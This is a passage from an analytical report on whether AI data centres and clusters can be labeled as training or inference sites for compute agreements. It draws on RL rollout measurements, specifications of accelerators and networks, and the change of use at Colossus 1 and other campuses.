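Response length explains part of the spread. Gholipour and colleagues attribute their lower figures to the shorter answers in their traces, and the share they measured rose from 49% to 58% when the model reasoned at length. Longer responses raise the share because a model generates tokens one at a time, while the trainer can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel.

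But length can't be the whole explanation, because on the A800s, responses were fourteen times longer in reasoning mode and the rollout share barely moved. Longer responses also give the trainer more tokens to process, so both parts of the step grow. How far the longest response exceeds the average probably matters more, because the whole cluster waits for the longest one. Without reasoning, a few responses ran to the limit of 8,192 tokens, more than twelve times the mean, while with reasoning the limit was less than twice the mean.

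The choice of tasks can even change whether a cluster counts as training or inference. Yang and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same RTX 4090s and changed only the questions. Generation took 56% of the time and training 39% on mathematics, compared with 32% and 47% on short code problems. Excluding the time spent switching between the two, the training share was 41% on mathematics and 59% on code. With a threshold of 50%, the cluster would be classified as inference when working on mathematics and as training when working on code.

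These percentages are shares of time, not of GPUs. When the same chips alternate between rollouts and training, a rollout share of 75% means that all of them are in the rollout phase 75% of the time, including chips that have finished and are waiting. Cheng and colleagues found that GPUs in one job with a 32-billion-parameter model spent half their time waiting for the slowest worker. If rollouts took 70–80% of that job's time, generation took only 20–30%. If the rest of the step counts as training and waiting time is excluded, the inference share is 40–60%. So the training or inference label may depend on whether an observer counts chips that a job has reserved but isn't using.

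With separate pools, generation and training both run continuously, and the number of chips in each pool determines the split. The share of time each phase takes in the first layout doesn't predict that number. Cheng and colleagues report that doubling the GPUs for rollouts made the whole job only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, because extra chips do little to speed up the longest response.

### A quarter of the arithmetic, most of the time

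For a model with $N$ active parameters, inference takes about $2N$ FLOP per token and training about $6N$. If the model generates each token once and the trainer uses it once, generation accounts for $2N$ of the $8N$ total, or 25%.

In practice, inference processes more tokens than that. The trainer discards some rollouts, and the model reads its instructions and the output of its tools as well as writing answers. If inference processes $k$ tokens for every token the trainer uses, its share of the FLOP is

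$$\frac{2kN}{2kN + 6N} = \frac{k}{k+3},$$

which reaches one half only at $k = 3$. Beam's rollout workers read more new input tokens than they generated for much of the campaign, partly because they had to process earlier text again whenever the weights changed. That suggests a $k$ well above 1. But the trainer also passes over instructions and tool output, which brings $k$ back down, so inference may or may not have done most of the arithmetic.

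The time shares are so much higher because memory, rather than arithmetic, limits generation, and as responses finish, fewer of them share the cost of each reading of the weights. The H100 measurements from Yang and colleagues allow a rough check. Their training phase includes an extra forward pass through a fixed copy of the model, so it takes about $8N$ FLOP per token against $2N$ for generation. If the 10% and 56% activity figures stand for the speed of the arithmetic, then the generation share of time should be

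$$\frac{2/0.10}{2/0.10 + 8/0.56} \approx 58\%,$$

although generation does only 20% of the arithmetic. They measured 52% to 59% on H100s. The agreement is closer than such crude inputs deserve, but it shows how one RL job can be mostly training in FLOP and mostly inference in accelerator-hours.

A rule that counts only the FLOP used for weight updates would therefore include most of the arithmetic in a simple RL job but miss most of the machines in a job like Beam's.

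### Other inference that goes into a model

Rollouts are only one use of inference in building a model. Before Beam's RL campaign, Reflection used an earlier version of the model to write example solutions, kept the good ones and trained on them. It also used AI agents to create practice tasks by examining code repositories, installing the software each repository depended on and writing tests for each task. Other agents then tried to pass the tests without solving the task, so that Reflection could discard weak tests. It kept nearly one million of several million candidate tasks for the final run.

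After RL, Reflection combined two specialised models into one through distillation, in which a student model learns to match the output of teacher models. At each step, the student generated 4,096 rollouts, and a teacher calculated which tokens it would have been most likely to produce at each point. The trainer then moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Each weight update therefore used data from inference by both the student and the teachers.

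Evaluation also uses inference. When Cursor tested a version of Composer 2 during training, its software automatically moved GPUs to a separate deployment and loaded the weights there. The deployment ran a copy of the production system, so the chips did the same work they would have done serving customers.

It is hard to say how much of a developer's computing goes into all of this. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Denain and Wu of Epoch AI (2026), provides the best indirect evidence. It estimates the share of three companies' R&D compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million out of $5 billion), 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference that year, which would put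 final training runs at about 7% of the company's compute spending.

The estimates are rough. To convert FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the chips ran and what they cost per hour. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about its video models, and falls to about 12% if those models are excluded. Because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

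The remaining 77–90% includes experiments and unreleased models, many of which involve training, so it isn't all inference. The estimate for a final run also includes post-training, so part of the 9.6% may have been used for rollouts. We can't tell from these figures how much R&D compute changes weights, but an observer who looks for one large training run will miss most of what a developer's research compute is used for.

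### If only weight updates count

One reply is to keep the narrow definition, in which only weight updates count as training. This classifies most chips clearly. Under it, 1,920 GPUs in Beam's largest configuration were training and 8,576 were doing inference. An inspector who could see what each chip was running would not have to ask how the operator intended to use the output. If a chip ran both kinds of work at once, the rule could count it as training.

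The definition works less well for sites. Suppose Reflection had put its two pools on different campuses. The smaller campus would be a training site and the larger one an inference site with a training share of zero, even though every rollout it generated was used to train the same model. Both labels would be accurate, but anyone estimating the size of the RL campaign from the training site alone would have to multiply that site's GPU count by between 4.9 and 6.4, and would need to know about the other campus to choose the multiplier. INTELLECT-2 and Composer 2 show that developers already split the work this way.

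The narrow definition could still work for a treaty that bans training altogether, because a rollout site can't improve the model without a trainer to change the weights. Inspectors who found and stopped every trainer would stop the RL campaign too. But the trainer may be less than a fifth of the whole operation, which makes it easier to hide. The definition would work less well for a treaty that limits the amount of computing instead of banning training, because most of the chips involved could be at sites that the limit doesn't cover.

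Classifying facilities by purpose would put the rollout site back in the training category, but an inspector would then need records of where its output goes. Even those records might not be enough to classify the site, because a developer could generate answers for customers today and decide next month to train on them.

Temporary rollout workers make the problem worse. *ECHO-2* (2026) describes a system that adds and releases them according to how much data the trainer needs, and INTELLECT-2 let machines join and leave at any time. A site that serves customers by day could generate rollouts for a trainer in another country during its quiet hours. Under the narrow definition, its training share would stay at zero, the same as if it had served customers during those hours.

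## Which hardware ties a site to one use

Machines can be moved between training and serving in hours only if they suit both, as the general-purpose GPUs that DeepSeek and Reflection used do. At a site whose chips, network or cooling suit only one kind of work, $\tau$ would be the time needed to replace that equipment, and the label "training" or "inference" could stay accurate for years.

### The case for a lasting label

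A company that expects to use a site only for inference can save money by leaving out equipment that only pretraining needs. The market for such sites is large. McKinsey projects that data-center demand from AI inference will grow from 20.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 93.3 gigawatts in 2030. Changing a site later can be slow. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) quotes Anton McGonnell of the chip company SambaNova, who puts the lead time for power and cooling equipment at 18 to 24 months.

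Google's latest chips are the best evidence for this view. Google used to roughly alternate between inference and training designs (ServeTheHome, *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). In April 2026 it announced one of each, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. The specifications below come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). HBM is a chip's main memory, SRAM is a much smaller and faster memory on the chip itself, and a pod is a group of chips that Google connects with its fastest links.

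| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main use, according to Google | Large-scale pretraining | Sampling, serving and reasoning |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic, in FLOP per second | $12.6 \times 10^{15}$ | $10.1 \times 10^{15}$ |
| HBM | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in the largest pod | 9,600 | 1,024 active |

Google claims that the 8t gives up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar of its previous TPU, and the 8i up to 1.8 times the inference performance per dollar. Such gains give an owner good reason to keep each chip on its intended job, but both claims compare a new chip with an older one, so they don't show how much an owner would lose by training on an 8i. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips can run various workloads. Whether a site keeps to training or inference therefore depends on how much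 pretraining and serving differ in what they need from each part of the site.

### Links between chips in a rack

In pretraining, chips that share a model exchange intermediate results at every layer, so they need very fast links. Serving can use much slower links if the whole model fits on one chip or server, but the largest mixture-of-experts models don't fit. Their operators spread the experts (the parallel blocks that process different tokens) over many chips, and every token travels to its experts and back at each layer.

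Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculate how much the links limit generation. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and sends each token to nine experts. Suppose each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time, each token consists of about 7,000 numbers, and each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back. Over a network link of 50 GB per second, one exchange takes

$$\frac{(1 + 2) \times 32 \times 9 \times 7{,}000 \text{ bytes}}{50 \text{ GB/s}} \approx 121 \text{ microseconds}.$$

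The GPUs alternate between two batches, so each layer takes two exchanges, and a full pass through the model takes $61 \times 2 \times 121$ microseconds, or 14.8 milliseconds. A user would get at most 67 tokens per second. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 GPUs at 900 GB per second, would raise the limit to about 1,200. Zhao and colleagues stress that the second figure is theoretical, and real systems fall short of both. Still, the calculation shows why a company that only serves models would pay for the fast links that people associate with training. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-center computing business, says in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026) that Nvidia's rack links are fast because the experts have to exchange data extremely quickly.

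Pretraining can also work without the fastest links. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links because of US export rules.

The remaining difference is mostly in how the links are arranged. Google connects its 8t chips in a torus, a grid in which each chip exchanges data directly only with its neighbours. This suits dense training, but data crossing 1,024 chips may need 16 hops. In serving, any chip may have to reach any other, so the 8i uses a layout called Boardfly, which needs at most seven hops. In November 2026 Google announced a third version, the TPU 8tx, which puts the training chip's silicon on the Boardfly network for inference. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the 8tx has a different host processor but the same accelerator as the 8t. An observer who identified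 only the accelerator therefore couldn't tell whether the system was an 8t or an 8tx.

### The network between racks

Training and serving still have very different network needs. Pretraining needs a fast network across the whole cluster, while serving needs one only within each copy of the model, such as the 144 GPUs of a DeepSeek generation unit. Google built a dedicated training network, Virgo, that connects over 134,000 8t chips. A buyer who only wanted to serve models could do without such a network.

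The type of network is a poor clue to a site's use, however. Microsoft connects its Maia 200 inference chips with standard Ethernet (Microsoft, 2026), but Nvidia also sells an Ethernet network for up to 512,000 GPUs. An observer would need to know the network's speed and how many chips it connects.

Even a site with fast links only inside each pod could pretrain a fairly large model. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* states, so its pretraining took about

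$$6 \times 23.4 \times 10^{9} \times 23.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

One pod of 1,024 TPU 8i chips has a peak of about $10^{19}$ FLOP per second. Google hasn't published how fast the 8i trains, but one pod would finish a run of this size in about 37 days at 10% of that peak, or about four months at 3%. A run a hundred times larger would take at least ten years on the same pod. So a weak network limits the size of the model a site can pretrain in a reasonable time, but an agreement that restricted models of Beam's size would still have to account for 8i pods.

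DeepSeek's serving pool also had enough chips to pretrain V3. It peaked at 2,224 H800s, slightly more than the 2,048 used for V3's pretraining. It is unknown whether the serving network could support a pretraining run across the whole pool.

### Memory and number formats

Generation needs memory bandwidth more than arithmetic, while pretraining needs arithmetic more. On paper, pretraining on 8i chips instead of 8t chips gives up about 20% of the arithmetic, and serving on 8t chips instead of 8i chips gives up about 24% of the memory bandwidth. The real penalties may be larger, since the 8i can keep three times as much data in its on-chip memory. They would make using the wrong chip more expensive, but not impossible.

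Model design can also change how much memory serving needs. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed KV cache of about 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 7 GB of cache in DeepSeek-V3 and 52 GB in the Llama model. With the smaller cache, a chip designed for training can serve more users at once.

Some inference chips have far too little memory for pretraining. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, a chip for fast generation, has only about 500 MB, all of it SRAM, whereas Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 280 GB of HBM. A rack of 256 LPUs therefore holds 128 GB, compared with about 20 TB for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. Beam's weights alone would fill four LPU racks at one byte per parameter, and the 7.7 TB that Reflection saved in each pretraining checkpoint would fill 60, before counting any intermediate results. This makes large-scale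 pretraining on LPUs impractical, so a hall containing only LPUs would remain an inference site until the owner replaced the chips.

Number formats used to separate training from inference more clearly. Training used at least 16 bits per number because small errors can build up over a long run. For serving, an operator could round the finished model's weights to 8 or 4 bits. DeepSeek then trained V3 largely in 8-bit formats and served it in the same formats. Google's training chip now has native 4-bit arithmetic, with a higher 4-bit peak than its inference chip. Inference chips also still support wider formats. Maia 200, for example, delivers over $5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second at 8 bits, about half its 4-bit rate. Pretraining on a chip limited to 4 bits would be hard today, but none of these accelerators has that limit.

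### Storage, cooling and power

Storage doesn't tie a site to one use for long, because an operator can add it without replacing the accelerators. Pretraining on text needs little storage speed. At four bytes per token, Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens come to 95 TB, and reading them over 21.9 days requires an average of 50 MB per second, which an ordinary laptop drive can supply. Saving checkpoints quickly requires more speed, as does training on images and video. Google designed the 8t's storage connection for datasets of a hundred petabytes, and reading one that size over the same period would require about 53 GB per second. Serving needs storage mainly for caches that no longer fit in the chips' memory, and Google Cloud now offers a separate storage system for them.

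Cooling affects which racks a building can hold more than whether it can use them for training or serving. Google cools both the 8t and the 8i with liquid. Buck says that Nvidia adopted liquid cooling partly to pack many GPUs close enough for short copper cables, and serving large models benefits from those cables too. A building that can cool a rack used for training can therefore usually cool the same rack when it is used for serving. An older air-cooled building may be unable to hold such racks. McGonnell says that newer GPU racks can need 120 to 250 kilowatts each and a reinforced floor.

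Shared rack designs may make it easier to replace specialised chips. Nvidia says its NVLink Fusion products will let operators change the mix of GPUs and other accelerators without replacing the racks, cooling or power supply. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* reports that Amazon plans to fit its future Trainium4 chips into racks with the same footprint, power and cooling as its GPU systems. If these plans work, the owner of a specialised site could convert it in the time it takes to buy and install chips, without rebuilding the hall.

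### What customers do with specialised chips

A chip's name can be a poor guide to its use. Amazon launched Trainium as a training chip, but Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* reports that customers now use it heavily for inference. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that most of the tokens in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, already run on Trainium. The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* suggests that he was also counting Inferentia2, Amazon's inference chip, so Trainium's share may be smaller. Anthropic has been training Claude models on a large Trainium2 cluster, and Amazon says that Anthropic uses Trainium for both training and deployment. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) offered the next version for both uses and said that Bedrock was already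 serving customers on it at launch.

Chips sold for inference also help make models. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes the chip of that name as an accelerator "built for inference", but adds that Microsoft's own model developers will use it for synthetic data and RL. The RL work is probably rollouts, though Microsoft doesn't specify.

Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the TPU 8i as optimised for "inference and reinforcement learning" and recommends the 8tx for both small-scale training and confidential inference. Business Standard's *TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* explains that 8tx customers can fine-tune, distil and run RL on the same machines that serve their models, so they don't have to move sensitive data to another cluster. Google still lists the whole eighth generation as "coming soon", so there is no public record yet of how customers use it.

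Nvidia has gone further and designed chips for a single phase of inference. In 2025 it announced Rubin CPX for prefill, which is limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. Lockwood notes in *Rubin CPX* that Nvidia replaced the HBM with 128 GB of GDDR7, a slower memory. Nvidia had shelved the chip by March 2026. Buck still thought it was a good idea, but said that existing GPUs were enough for prefill and that Nvidia wanted to concentrate on generation.

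Nvidia put its generation racks, the Groq 3 LPX, into full production in August 2026, and Nebius was the first AI cloud to adopt them. They normally work alongside GPUs. At each layer of the model, the LPUs run the experts while the GPUs handle attention and hold the cache. Buck describes pairing two LPX racks with one rack of Rubin GPUs, so a hall built this way could still train on the GPU racks, which make up a third of the total.

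He also says that LPX adds little for offline inference and ordinary chatbots, and that GPUs can serve everything. Offline inference probably includes most synthetic data generation and many rollouts, so developers have a reason to keep buying GPUs for this work. Reflection ran both the training pool and the inference pool of Beam's RL campaign on GB300s. The accelerators at a site like that don't tie it to either training or inference.

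### Smaller sites for inference

Developers are also looking for much smaller sites. In September 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were exploring deals for existing facilities of roughly 20 to 30 megawatts. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, both companies were looking in the Nordic countries and holding similar talks in the United States, and Anthropic was also looking in the UK. The companies need computing sooner than their gigawatt campuses can supply it. Tom's Hardware expects them to use the small sites for inference, because operators can spread inference over many separate clusters. Anthropic declined to comment, and OpenAI said only that different workloads need different infrastructure.

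A site of this size may be large enough for pretraining. Beam's pretraining job used 64 GPUs in each rack, so its 6,144 GPUs needed 96 racks. At McGonnell's 120 to 250 kilowatts per rack, those would draw between 11.5 and 24 megawatts, plus power for cooling. Most sites of 20 to 30 megawatts would therefore have enough power for the whole cluster, if the building could cool it and the operator installed a suitable network. Such sites are small compared with campuses planned for much larger models.

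SambaNova's proposal for older buildings would restrict a site's use more firmly. In November 2026 McGonnell said that the company's air-cooled racks could go into existing telecom and colocation sites (buildings that rent space to several companies) without the expensive changes that dense GPU racks require. The racks handle generation, and SambaNova demonstrated them alongside Intel GPUs that handle prefill and have no HBM. McGonnell was promoting his own product, so his account of how badly GPUs fit these buildings needs independent confirmation. If he is right, neither the chips nor the building would suit pretraining a large model, and the site would be one of the few that could be labeled an inference site for the life of its equipment.

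### Why conversion is easier in one direction

An owner can usually turn a pretraining site into a serving site without new hardware. The network between racks will be faster than serving requires, and the chips may have less memory bandwidth than inference chips, but the owner has already paid for both. Location matters less than McKinsey's emphasis on sites near cities suggests. At the 67 tokens per second that Zhao and colleagues calculate, a 500-token answer takes more than seven seconds, and a 30-millisecond round trip to a site perhaps 2,000 kilometres away adds less than 0.5%. Distance would matter more for services such as live speech, and at 1,200 tokens per second, where the same round trip adds about 7%.

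Turning a serving site into a pretraining site may require a new network, different chips or a new cooling system. Hardware can therefore make an inference label last, but not a training label. This hardware limit applies only to updating a large model's weights at that site. The machines can still generate rollouts and synthetic data for a trainer elsewhere, as in INTELLECT-2 and Composer 2, and many could fine-tune or pretrain smaller models.

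Several sites can also share one pretraining run, but they have to exchange far more data than in RL. At two bytes each, the gradients for a model of Beam's size take over 13 minutes to send on a 10-gigabit link, as long as a full copy of its weights. That is far too long to wait at every step. A link a hundred times faster would cut the time to eight seconds. The operator could also let each site take many steps between exchanges, although the copies of the model would drift apart in the meantime.

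Operators who can pay for fast connections can now buy equipment for training across several sites. Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* (2026) reports that Google's design allows up to 134,000 8t chips in one data center and a million in a training cluster that spans several. Nvidia says that its Spectrum-XGS network lets several facilities work as one and makes exchanges between their GPUs 1.9 times as fast. These are vendors' claims about well-connected sites, and they don't apply to an isolated telecom building with slow chips. But a 25-megawatt site full of GPUs could take part in a training run far too large for it to complete alone, so an inspector would also have to check which other sites it connects to and how fast.

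## How a campus changes use over its lifetime

An operator can switch a GPU cluster between training and inference in hours. A whole campus can also change use when its owner moves training elsewhere or rents the site to another company. The best-documented case is Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in 2024 to develop its Grok models. Less than two years later, Anthropic rented all of it and said it would use the chips to serve its customers.

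### Colossus 1 from construction to lease

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* tracks the site through satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. In the table, IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

| Date | Capacity (H100e) | IT power | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | 0 | 0 | Builders add a road and begin converting a former Electrolux building |
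| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 | 35 MW | First computing capacity |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | Capacity quadruples |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s online |
| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | xAI adds 30,000 B200s |
| 17 September 2025 | 209,000 | 268 MW | Work on cooling and a third substation |
| 7 November 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | Expected start of power from the third substation |
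| 6 May 2026 | 276,000 | 340 MW | Anthropic announces its agreement |
| 15 June 2026 | 276,000 | 340 MW | No major change since February |

In February 2025, xAI reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs". This is the best public evidence that the site handled very large training runs, though it is unclear from the wording whether a single run used that many chips.

Training then moved elsewhere. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and now calls the AI business SpaceXAI. Explaining why he had agreed to the lease, Musk wrote that "SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2", as Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Musk didn't say when, so an outsider who still called Colossus 1 a training site in April 2026 may already have been wrong.

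It is also unclear what xAI did with the chips between the end of training and the lease. The night before the announcement, xAI told customers that it would retire Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models within two weeks. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, asks whether xAI had been serving those models from Colossus 1. The timing fits, but companies retire models for many reasons. If so, the site switched from training to serving before it changed tenants.

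On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1's capacity and would have access within the month. It put that capacity at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs. SpaceX said in its S-1, quoted by Willison, that capacity would increase through May and June at a reduced fee. If that schedule held, the handover took at most about eight weeks.

The site had changed use, but Musk's company was still training large models elsewhere. Ji quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who called the lease "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model". Two weeks later, however, SpaceX disclosed in the same S-1 that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

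### What Anthropic has run there

Anthropic said in May that the SpaceX compute would "directly improve capacity" for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. Its compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote that the company would use the site for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). A week after the announcement, the market research firm IDC wrote in *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) that the same compute was for "training and inference workloads."

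These descriptions needn't conflict, because Anthropic was stating a plan and IDC may have been describing what the lease allowed. IDC cites no source for the training part of its description, and it adds that inference "now carries more of the operational burden". Brown's statement is better evidence of what Anthropic intended.

Neither company has published a breakdown of what has run there since. A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic could have filled the site with customers' requests. The investment bank Mirae Asset Securities estimated that Colossus 1 could earn $5–6 billion a year in rent, or $420–500 million a month, according to *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* in Tom's Hardware. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, or about $400 million a month, according to figures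 Tom's Hardware took from Anthropic's prospectus. Using all of Colossus 1 for serving would therefore have roughly doubled that spending, at a time when Anthropic had more demand than it could meet.

But Anthropic treats its computing as a shared pool. It could serve subscribers from Memphis and move research onto the Google or Amazon chips this frees up, or do the reverse. Subscribers would get higher usage limits either way. Anthropic raised several limits on the day of the announcement but expected the new chips to arrive over the following weeks, so it probably relied on other machines at first.

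Later payments show that Anthropic remained a tenant, but not what it used the chips for, because its rent would be the same for any workload. SpaceX had revenue of $14.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). One customer accounted for 34.5% of that, or about $5.0 billion, across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that Bloomberg, citing an unnamed person, identified the customer as Anthropic. It is reasonable to call Colossus 1 an "inference site", but the label is based on one tenant's stated plans from May 2026.

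### Why SpaceX stopped using it

Musk didn't explain in his statement why training moved. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) gives an explanation from unnamed people familiar with the matter. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three connected campuses. The connection between Colossus 1 and the other two, more than 10 miles away, caused delays, and ageing network equipment made them worse. Colossus 1 also had a mix of chip generations, while the other two sites used Nvidia's Blackwell chips more uniformly. SpaceX didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

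Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same Bloomberg report, so this isn't independent confirmation. Constantin concludes that SpaceX leased the site because it couldn't make the site work for its own models, not because it had spare capacity. Ludlow also writes that SpaceX wasn't fully using the site.

The distance was probably a small part of the problem. Light takes about 80 microseconds to travel 10 miles through optical fibre, and a step of a large training run usually takes seconds. Old switches or too little bandwidth would slow training much more, because the campuses must exchange large amounts of data at every step. Better equipment might have fixed that, but SpaceX reportedly decided that the site was worth more as a rental.

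Mirae's analysts emphasise the mix of chips. In synchronised training, all the chips have to finish a step before any can start the next, so faster chips wait for slower ones. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss. They count an H100 and an H200 as equal in peak arithmetic and a B200 as about 2.5 times as fast. If the 30,000 B200s had to run at the speed of an H100, the site's 230,000 chips would deliver

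$$\frac{230{,}000}{276{,}000} \approx 83\%$$

of their combined peak. A loss of 17% is expensive, but xAI could have avoided most of it by giving the faster chips a larger share of each batch, or by training on the other 200,000 and using the B200s for something else. Supporting several generations also takes engineering work, which this estimate ignores.

Tom's Hardware links the mixed design to a reported utilisation of 11%, compared with 40% or more at Google and Meta. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* credits the 11% figure to The Information and applies it to all the company's chips. Axios says it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from weak demand and how much from inefficient use. If the figure measures arithmetic performed as a share of the chips' peak, heavy inference could also produce it. In the tests by Yang and colleagues described earlier, the matrix units of H100s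 were active 10% of the time during generation. The 11% figure is therefore poor evidence that Colossus 1 had failed at training.

Harrison Rolfes of the data company PitchBook gave Axios a simpler explanation, that the site had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into". Leasing it also let SpaceX avoid a multibillion-dollar write-down on unused chips before its share sale. Rolfes's explanation would be consistent with the technical problems Ludlow describes, since a company has more reason to rent out a site that is awkward to use and partly idle.

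The technical account is also consistent with the jobs xAI ran in 2025. A site can handle a very large run on its own and still be a poor part of a three-campus cluster a year later. The Tom's Hardware headline that the design "couldn't be used to train Grok" goes further than the evidence. Even if the 200,000 H100s and H200s reached only 11% of a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each, they would deliver

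$$200{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.11 \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

in a day. At that rate, an amount of computing equal to Beam's whole pretraining would take less than two days. For an agreement that restricts models of Beam's size, Colossus 1 would still be a potential training site.

### What changed in the outside record

After the agreement, Epoch AI listed Anthropic as the site's user, based on Anthropic's announcement. It also assumed from the announcement that use began on 1 June. The satellite image of 15 June showed solar panels next to the facility but no major change to the data center since February.

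The images had shown much more activity the previous autumn, when workers removed some chillers and added cooling towers, and Epoch AI temporarily lowered its capacity estimate by about a quarter. Nothing in that record suggests a new tenant or use at the time. An observer who relied on construction to detect changes of use would have reported one in September 2025 and missed the real change the following spring.

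Colossus 2 is no easier to label as a training or inference site. SpaceX was training Grok 5 there in May 2026, but Anthropic's agreements also gave it capacity at the site. By October, SpaceX was renting data-center capacity to Google and Reflection as well, although Khaleej Times doesn't say at which campus. The fact that Grok 5 trained at Colossus 2 therefore doesn't show what most of the site's chips were doing.

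### Prometheus and Abilene

Meta's Prometheus campus, by contrast, may be changing use mostly by adding new capacity rather than converting the old. GlobeSt, a property news site, reports Epoch AI's finding that Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017 and turned to frontier AI in early 2025. Epoch AI expected its power capacity to grow from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. If the 319 megawatts represent the campus before the expansion, more than three-quarters of the final capacity would be new.

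Growth on that scale is visible from outside because it needs new buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. Satellite images may show that a campus has moved from ordinary computing to frontier AI without showing whether it is used for training, inference or both.

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle operates for OpenAI, was running both training and inference while most of it was still under construction. In March 2026, two of its eight buildings were doing this work on Nvidia GB200 racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. The developer, Crusoe, was due to finish the other six by the middle of the year, bringing the campus to about 1.2 gigawatts. It is unclear from the article whether each building did both kinds of work or only one. If each did only one, "training" or "inference" could accurately describe a single building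 without describing the whole campus. Any measurement in March of how the campus divided its work between the two would have covered only a quarter of the planned buildings.

Plans for a site can also change before anyone builds it. OpenAI considered taking another 600 megawatts at Abilene, then decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Nvidia reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to secure the space and approached Meta about leasing it. A training or inference label based on OpenAI's expected use would have been out of date before any chips arrived.

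### Where older chips go

Chips are often expected to move to less demanding work as they age. Developers want the newest ones for their largest training runs, preferably in one uniform cluster. When a new generation arrives, it often goes into a new building designed for its power and cooling needs, and the largest runs move there. The older cluster is then free for smaller training jobs, experiments, rollouts and serving. Serving works well with a mix of chip generations because each copy of a model runs on its own group of chips, independently of the others.

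A campus has plenty of time to change use while its chips still work. Nvidia planned to release Rubin in 2026, an "Ultra" version in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's Abilene report. At one new version a year, a chip that works for five years spends about four of them behind the newest model. Anthropic's prospectus lists five-year equipment leases with Broadcom for Google's TPUs, which suggests that both companies expect the chips to stay useful for at least that long.

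Rental prices show that older chips are still in demand. The average rate for an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022, reached $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up 40% from October 2025, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Live in the Future cites. If the H200s rented at the same rate, Colossus 1's 200,000 H100s and H200s would bring in about $4.1 billion a year when fully rented, compared with $2.9 billion at the October price. Owners therefore have a strong reason to lease out an older cluster instead of retiring it.

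Limited power, however, gives owners a reason to replace old chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the original chips at Colossus 1 provided about 720 H100e per megawatt of IT power, while the B200s provided about 1,230. Replacing all the H100s and H200s with B200s within the same 340 megawatts would raise capacity by roughly half, to about 417,000 H100e. Where a new power connection takes years, an owner may prefer to put new chips in an old building, and the site could then return to frontier training.

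The move from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 only partly fits the expected pattern. Mirae's analysts describe the older site as effectively a retired first-generation asset, with SpaceXAI's main training work on the newer one. But the B200s at Colossus 1, which made up 28% of the site's capacity, had been there for less than ten months when Anthropic announced the lease. SpaceX leased out the whole site, including these newer chips, so the age of an individual chip didn't determine its new use.

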